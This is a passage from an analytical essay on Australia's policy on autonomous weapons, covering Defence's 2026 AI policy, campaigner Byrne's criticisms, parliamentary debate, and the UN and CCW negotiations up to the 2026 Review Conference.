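Australian officials usually answer questions about autonomous weapons by referring to the System of Control, a set of legal, technical and command checks that applies to all weapons. The Article 36 legal review comes first, followed by policies and procedures for testing and operating a weapon. Defence told the committee that it would not deploy a weapon it could not use lawfully.

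Byrne objects that none of these checks specifies how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. A reviewer might approve a munition that searches ten square kilometres for half an hour, and later one that searches a hundred for a day. The framework has no limit that would rule out the second. Defence could reply that the right amount of control depends on the weapon and the place. In October 2019 General Angus Campbell, then chief of the Defence Force, told senators there was "no one answer" to where the human is in the system.

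That is a reasonable objection to one rule for every weapon, but Defence could still set a minimum. Julie Bishop came closest to setting one when, as foreign minister, she wrote that Australian policy would always require "human interaction" with autonomous systems, a requirement someone could meet by switching a weapon on and walking away.

Caldwell also argued that if Defence will never use an unlawful weapon, and fully autonomous weapons are unlawful, it should be easy to rule them out. Her argument does not commit Defence to doing so, because Defence does not accept that all such weapons are unlawful.

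A 2021 paper that Defence commissioned on the ethics of military AI proposed more specific tools: a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for legal and ethical assurance. Byrne complained that Defence had not made the tools official policy, and that the paper did not address the central problem of letting machines decide whom to kill. McNabb (2021) made the second complaint for SafeGround soon after the paper appeared, in *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*. Byrne's first complaint is the more practical one, since the tools will have little effect if nobody has to use them.

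She was also dissatisfied with the government's answer in April 2023 to written parliamentary questions about the risk that other countries would buy Australian systems and adapt them for unlawful use. As Byrne quotes it, the reply on behalf of the defence minister, Richard Marles, was that "there is no widely agreed definition of autonomous weapons" and that Defence exports a range of goods and technologies. She said the government avoided confirming whether Australian companies or Trusted Autonomous Systems projects were exporting such technology. Her criticism is fair, because the government could have named the relevant products, or explained why it would not, without first agreeing on a definition.

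### The 2026 Defence AI policy

In early February 2026, Byrne wrote that it was "yet to be seen" whether Australian policy would rule out delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. She wanted requirements for human control in the design and use of weapons. She criticised the government for not recognising fully autonomous weapons that target people as morally and legally unacceptable. She also noted that the ethics checklist still had no official status.

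The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) came out by mid-March. Its copyright date is 2025, so officials had probably written most of it before her article appeared. It covers everything from office software to weapons and improves on the earlier position in several ways.

One identifiable official, whom Defence calls the Accountable Officer, must be accountable for what the AI does at every stage of a system's life, from research to retirement. An officer who hands over the job must document the system's risks and limits and explain them to the successor. This goes further than the earlier assurance that the chain of command was accountable. But Defence's examples of Accountable Officers, such as capability managers and design authorities, oversee equipment. The policy does not specify what a commander must know about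 a target area before launching a weapon.

Staff working on AI in a weapon must seek legal advice as early as possible, including on when the weapon needs a legal review. The advice may be to review the weapon at more than one stage, which could help when a software update changes how it recognises targets. The relationship between a system's inputs and outputs must also be traceable, and the system must work reliably for a well-defined purpose. These requirements partly meet the campaign's demand that people understand what will trigger an attack.

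The gap is that the policy sets no minimum level of human control for weapons. The Accountable Officer must choose a suitable "control model", Defence's term for how people and AI systems work together, and the examples range from direct human oversight to "Machine-Machine-Teaming". An officer could decide that a loitering munition needs a human to approve each strike, or only a supervisor. Nothing in the policy expressly prevents the officer from letting the munition select and attack people without approval, provided that the arrangement passes legal review and the other checks.

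The policy therefore gives Byrne clearer accountability but not the prohibition she wanted. It does not ban targeting people, require limits on area or duration, or mention the 2021 checklist. It also omits the principle Foreign Minister Penny Wong stated at the UN a few months earlier, that machines must never make decisions of life and death.

Byrne's criticism has support from a contributor to The Strategist who favours the military build-up. In June 2026, three months after the policy appeared, the contributor still wanted Australia to take a clear position on the limits of AI in defence decisions, and pointed out that the US Department of Defense requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons that select and engage targets. Australia could tighten its rules by adopting the same requirement, although Byrne distrusts US influence.

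### Parliament

The campaign's clearest connection to parliament was Maria Vamvakinou, then a Labor MP from Melbourne. On 23 November 2021 she told the House of Representatives that Australia should support binding international rules and regulate human control domestically. SafeGround later counted her speech and a notice of motion among its campaign highlights. Her proposals closely matched the campaign's, so the campaign probably influenced her, though she could have reached the same view herself.

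The connection is weaker for two other Labor MPs. Josh Wilson put questions to Defence in August 2021, and it replied that a ban or a new legal framework would be premature. SafeGround's *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation* reported that Andrew Leigh criticised Australia's "somewhat opaque approach" in a speech that year. SafeGround publicised both interventions, but that does not show it prompted them. All three MPs were in opposition at the time. Australia continued to reject new international law after Labor won government in May 2022, although Byrne thought the new government took a more constructive part in the talks.

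The campaign also invites politicians, including members of state parliaments, to sign a parliamentary pledge. Signatories promise to support their governments in negotiating a law that "rejects the automation of killing" and ensures meaningful human control. SafeGround's 2025 briefing promotes the pledge but names no Australian signatories, so it doesn't show how much support the pledge has in Canberra.

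In Parliament's most detailed examination of autonomous weapons, the committee that heard Defence's reasons reached the opposite conclusion to Byrne's. Reviewing the department's annual report for 2022–23, it found that existing humanitarian law could regulate the weapons. It relied partly on Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, who said that a state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The committee also asked Defence to test AI systems thoroughly and train people in their limitations. It cited no evidence from SafeGround in its chapter on autonomous weapons.

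The strongest case for a prohibition in that chapter came from the Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body. It wanted an "informed human in the loop", meaning someone who actively checks the machine's recommendations and knows about automation bias. It argued for prohibiting lethal technology that could not work this way. The commission also objected that governments review the legality of their own weapons, need not publish the results and face no penalty for skipping a review. The committee said it found the opposing evidence persuasive, but it did not explain why this objection was wrong.

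The Australian Human Rights Commission's view is close to Byrne's, and she often cites it. But there is no sign that SafeGround persuaded the commission, which has its own expertise in technology and human rights. Its *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024) refers to the commission's own earlier submissions and speeches on the subject. Byrne's campaigning also cannot have led to Toby Walsh's 2017 open letter, in which 122 AI experts in Australia called for a ban, because the letter came more than a year before SafeGround joined the campaign.

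The campaign's allies also put pressure on the government. Amnesty International wrote to Foreign Minister Marise Payne in November 2021 in support of a treaty (Atkinson, 2021, *Amnesty Calls on Australia to Support a Ban on Killer Robots*), and later held a webinar with SafeGround. Human Rights Watch's *Australia Needs to Act on Killer Robots* (2024) urged the government to respond to the Human Rights Commissioner and civil society groups. The government has not changed its policy on the main demand, and any policy change would be hard to credit to one organisation because so many have made similar demands.

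## International campaigning and the United Nations talks

The treaty Byrne wants on autonomous weapons needs the agreement of other governments as well as Australia's. Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Byrne has followed the talks closely in her articles. There are few records of her own work abroad, and most date from 2019 and 2020.

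### Byrne's work abroad

In March 2019, two months after SafeGround joined the coalition, Byrne went to Berlin for the coalition's first international gathering in five years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) lists her as SafeGround's only representative among nearly 100 campaigners. She was not a scheduled speaker. The programme covered building national campaigns, finding sympathetic members of parliament and getting press coverage, all of which she later did in Australia.

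A round of CCW talks opened in Geneva straight afterwards, but there is no evidence that she stayed for it. She was not in the campaign's delegation to the CCW's annual meeting that November. Wareham and Kantack (2020), in *Report on Activities*, name more than two dozen delegates from 13 organisations, and SafeGround is not among them. In late August 2020 the international campaign hosted Byrne and Yennie Sayle, a youth engagement intern, on one of its live Instagram sessions to talk about universities and their work in Australia, according to Reaching Critical Will's *September E-News* (2020).

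Her best-documented international work came a few days later, on 4 and 9 September 2020, when she took part in an expert discussion at the UN75 Global Governance Forum, an event for the UN's 75th anniversary. The New York office of Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, convened the group. *Moving Beyond the 11 Guiding Principles to a Multilateral Instrument* (Lehmann, 2020) lists Byrne as a "Youth Campaigner" among 13 participants, who included a German minister of state, a Chilean diplomat, a retired US Air Force major general and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

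The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what somebody said but not who said it, so Byrne's contribution is unknown. A large majority wanted progress towards a binding instrument that would require meaningful human control over each attack. Most expected this to be a new CCW protocol, though some raised a General Assembly process or separate talks like those on landmines and cluster munitions. The group also thought it unrealistic to expect companies to follow voluntary codes, because states buy the weapons and set the requirements. This conclusion is awkward for the Australian campaign, which had asked companies for voluntary policies in its report the month before.

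Some of the group's first results went into a "UN75 Roadmap", according to Friedrich Ebert Stiftung's *New Alliances for Meaningful Human Control* (2020). The forum was not a negotiation between states, and no government had to act on the roadmap. Byrne evidently valued the work, since the forum is the only international event in her 2023 author biography.

Her later articles describe the campaign's 2023 conference in Costa Rica, a regional meeting in Manila that December and the Vienna conference of April 2024. She does not say that she attended any of them.

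Byrne's organisation, SafeGround, has done more at the UN than she has in person. It began contacting Pacific governments in September 2021 and at first tried to interest them in the Geneva talks. However, their missions in Geneva dealt mostly with trade, and Nauru was the only Pacific island state in the CCW. SafeGround turned to New York instead, on the advice of the Australian branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Jeanne Wills went there for SafeGround in October 2024 and spoke with representatives of six Pacific states (Eliseussen, 2025, *Mobilising Pacific Voices on Autonomous Weapons at the UN General Assembly*). Eleven Pacific states voted for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, but so did most of the world, so it is hard to tell how much difference SafeGround made.

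### How one state can stop a decision

The CCW has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), and they decide by consensus. The chair reads out a proposal and declares it agreed if nobody objects. There is no vote, so a single state can block a decision. The same rule applies in the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that does the detailed work on autonomous weapons.

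Short of rejecting a text outright, a state can use the rule to hold up the agenda or to have a word removed before it agrees to a sentence. At the preparatory meeting for the CCW's 2026 Review Conference, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on condition that non-governmental organisations spoke only on their specialities and accused no state of anything. Otherwise, the Russian delegate said, the decision would be "null and void". The exchange is in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). Campaigners attend these meetings as observers, so a dispute over procedure can limit what they are able to say.

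The previous Review Conference, in December 2021, had also ended without agreement on rules for autonomous weapons. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* blamed opposition from Russia and the United States in particular. In 2023 the parties gave the Group the new task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Those words let supporters of a treaty work on the same document as states that wanted only a political declaration. The Dutch chair began drafting the document, known as the rolling text, in 2024.

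Byrne wrote for the Australian Institute of International Affairs in 2023 that a handful of militarised states, "most notably Russia", had used the consensus rule to prevent any outcome. A year later she saw no sign that the Group would ever agree, and argued in Declassified Australia that countries needed to look outside the CCW.

### Who would be in the room

Her other reason for leaving the CCW was that, by her count, 64 states were outside it, 16 of them in Australia's region, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and most of the small Pacific island states. Her total was close. The convention has 128 parties, but two of them, the Holy See and Palestine, are not UN member states, so 67 of the UN's 193 members are outside it. All 67 can speak and vote in the General Assembly. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), at least two dozen of them attended a General Assembly meeting on autonomous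 weapons in May 2025. Human Rights Watch also prefers the General Assembly because it can consider human rights and ethics as well as the law of war.

Australia insists that the CCW is the right forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Byrne reported that its delegation in Vienna called for inclusive and diverse participation while defending the CCW, which most of its Pacific neighbours have not joined. Australia could answer that they are free to join, but a small foreign ministry may not have the staff to follow another set of meetings in Geneva.

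A better argument for the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it. A treaty without them would bind few of the countries most likely to build advanced autonomous weapons. Byrne answers that a new treaty would set clear international norms, which may influence states that do not sign. A CCW protocol would not guarantee the participation of these five countries either, because each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The military powers would still have control over the wording, so Russia could spend years weakening a text and then decline to join.

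### The landmine and blinding-laser precedents

The campaign against landmines, in which SafeGround began, is the clearest example of moving negotiations out of the CCW. CCW members spent 1995 and early 1996 revising the convention's rules on mines and produced new restrictions, but no ban. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated the text at a conference in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could outvote the rest. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled in 2006, and had a treaty within two years.

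The Mine Ban Treaty shows that a treaty can have some effect even if the countries with the largest armies don't join. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States restricted its own use for long periods. But Russia never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving because they wanted to be able to use mines against a Russian attack. They had joined when they felt fairly safe. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure from the start, since many armies expect these weapons to matter far more in future wars than mines do.

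Byrne also cites blinding lasers, which she says states banned before anyone had made them. This is not quite right, because prototypes already existed when CCW members adopted the ban in October 1995. The Chinese company Norinco had been offering a portable laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs. The US Army had developed a laser system that soldiers could fit to a rifle and that could damage eyes as well as optical sights, but it cancelled the programme that same month. The ban did come before armies had used such weapons widely, which is still a rare achievement.

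The laser ban also supports Australia's choice of forum better than Byrne's, because states agreed to it by consensus inside the CCW. They could agree partly because the ban was narrow. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not range-finders or lasers aimed at enemy optics. No major army gave up anything it considered essential. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require armies to give up more, and the war in Ukraine has given them much stronger reasons to refuse.

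### Australia's votes and statements, 2019–2025

In October 2019 the campaign counted 30 states in favour of a ban and about a dozen against any new law. Wareham and Kantack published a list of eight opponents, including Australia, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. In 2020 the Australian government still called a ban "premature".

By 2023 Byrne thought Australia was acting "more constructively" in the Group. Australia supported possible measures on how states design, develop and use autonomous weapons, but insisted that these should not reflect a legal requirement. It also said that it "remains to be convinced new international law is required". That wording is softer than "premature" because it implies that Australia could be convinced, but the practical result was the same.

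The General Assembly took up the subject that autumn. Disarmament resolutions are voted on twice, first in the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and then in the full Assembly, or plenary. Byrne wrote that the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Those are the committee's figures, and the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) dates the committee's approval to 1 November. The plenary adopted the resolution in December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. SafeGround similarly reported the committee's vote on the 2024 resolution, 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, as the Assembly's. The plenary vote that December was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

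These majorities are large because the resolutions required little. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General on states' views, and the second set up consultations in New York for 2025. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted for the first while opposing a treaty, so the totals don't measure support for one. SafeGround (2025) accuses Australia of helping to narrow the 2024 resolution before the vote. At the consultations on 12 May 2025, an Australian diplomat spoke for 21 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

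Foreign Minister Penny Wong went further in the UN Security Council that September. "Decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines," she said, "and together we must set the rules and establish the norms." A summary by the news aggregator Particle News puts these words beside a warning about combining AI with nuclear weapons, so she was speaking about more than the drones and submarines that concern Byrne. Still, she said "never" and did not limit it to nuclear weapons.

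Two months later, 44 states told the CCW's annual meeting in a paper that they were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text. Australia did not sign it. Byrne found this hard to reconcile with Wong's speech and with Australia's statement in October that it wanted to work with others on the Group's next steps. In the First Committee that November, Australia was one of 156 states that voted for a resolution supporting the CCW's work with a view to negotiations. It then joined a group of states in adding that any negotiations must take place in the CCW, without prejudging the outcome.

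Wong's words do not commit Australia to a treaty, because a government can follow a principle without one and "norms" need not be binding. But the 44 states were proposing talks in the forum Australia had chosen, on a text whose legal status was still open. Australia may have thought the draft was not ready, but it could then have said which parts needed work. Unless it did, Byrne's complaint that its support for progress "appears empty" is fair.

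### The 2026 talks

The Group had two sessions left before its mandate ran out. Australia was the sixth most frequent speaker at the first, in March 2026, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring arm. Automated Decision Research counted 26 states that backed negotiations on the rolling text for the first time in March, many of them through a joint African statement. By the end of the second session, on 4 September, 76 states backed negotiations, including 70 CCW parties. It was the first time a majority of the convention's members had asked for negotiations on a particular text.

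The majority had no power to start them. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the Group adopted its report that week only after the United States and Russia had weakened it considerably. The decision on what to do next passed to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November.

Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Most states then supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted it within a year. Halfway through the week the campaign announced that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold, who wants a treaty and criticises the result, describes how the proposal shrank behind closed doors:

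- **Thursday evening:** delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, the sign that a passage is not agreed. Some wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
- **Friday afternoon:** the text offered a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- **Saturday, about 2 a.m.:** states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The text no longer promised that the instrument would be binding.
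- **Saturday, 3.30 a.m.:** "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its members can still make that instrument a binding protocol at a later meeting, but any one of them can block this. Ziegler likewise describes the agreement as a minimal consensus, without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

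Løvold does not mention Australia, so it is unclear from his account whether Australia backed the 2028 protocol or was content with the weaker text. Byrne has made no known public comment on the outcome. The result largely matches her 2024 prediction, although the CCW did reach a limited agreement, and Australia can now cite the continuing work on an instrument as a reason to stay with the CCW.

States that want to negotiate outside the CCW have a recent model besides the landmine treaty. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted it the following July. Australia and every nuclear-armed country refused to take part. A similar vote on autonomous weapons would require many supporters to go further than they have so far. In the Group's last session, 47 countries signed a joint statement asking for negotiations "within the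 CCW", and some may prefer a slow process that includes Russia and the United States to a faster one without them.
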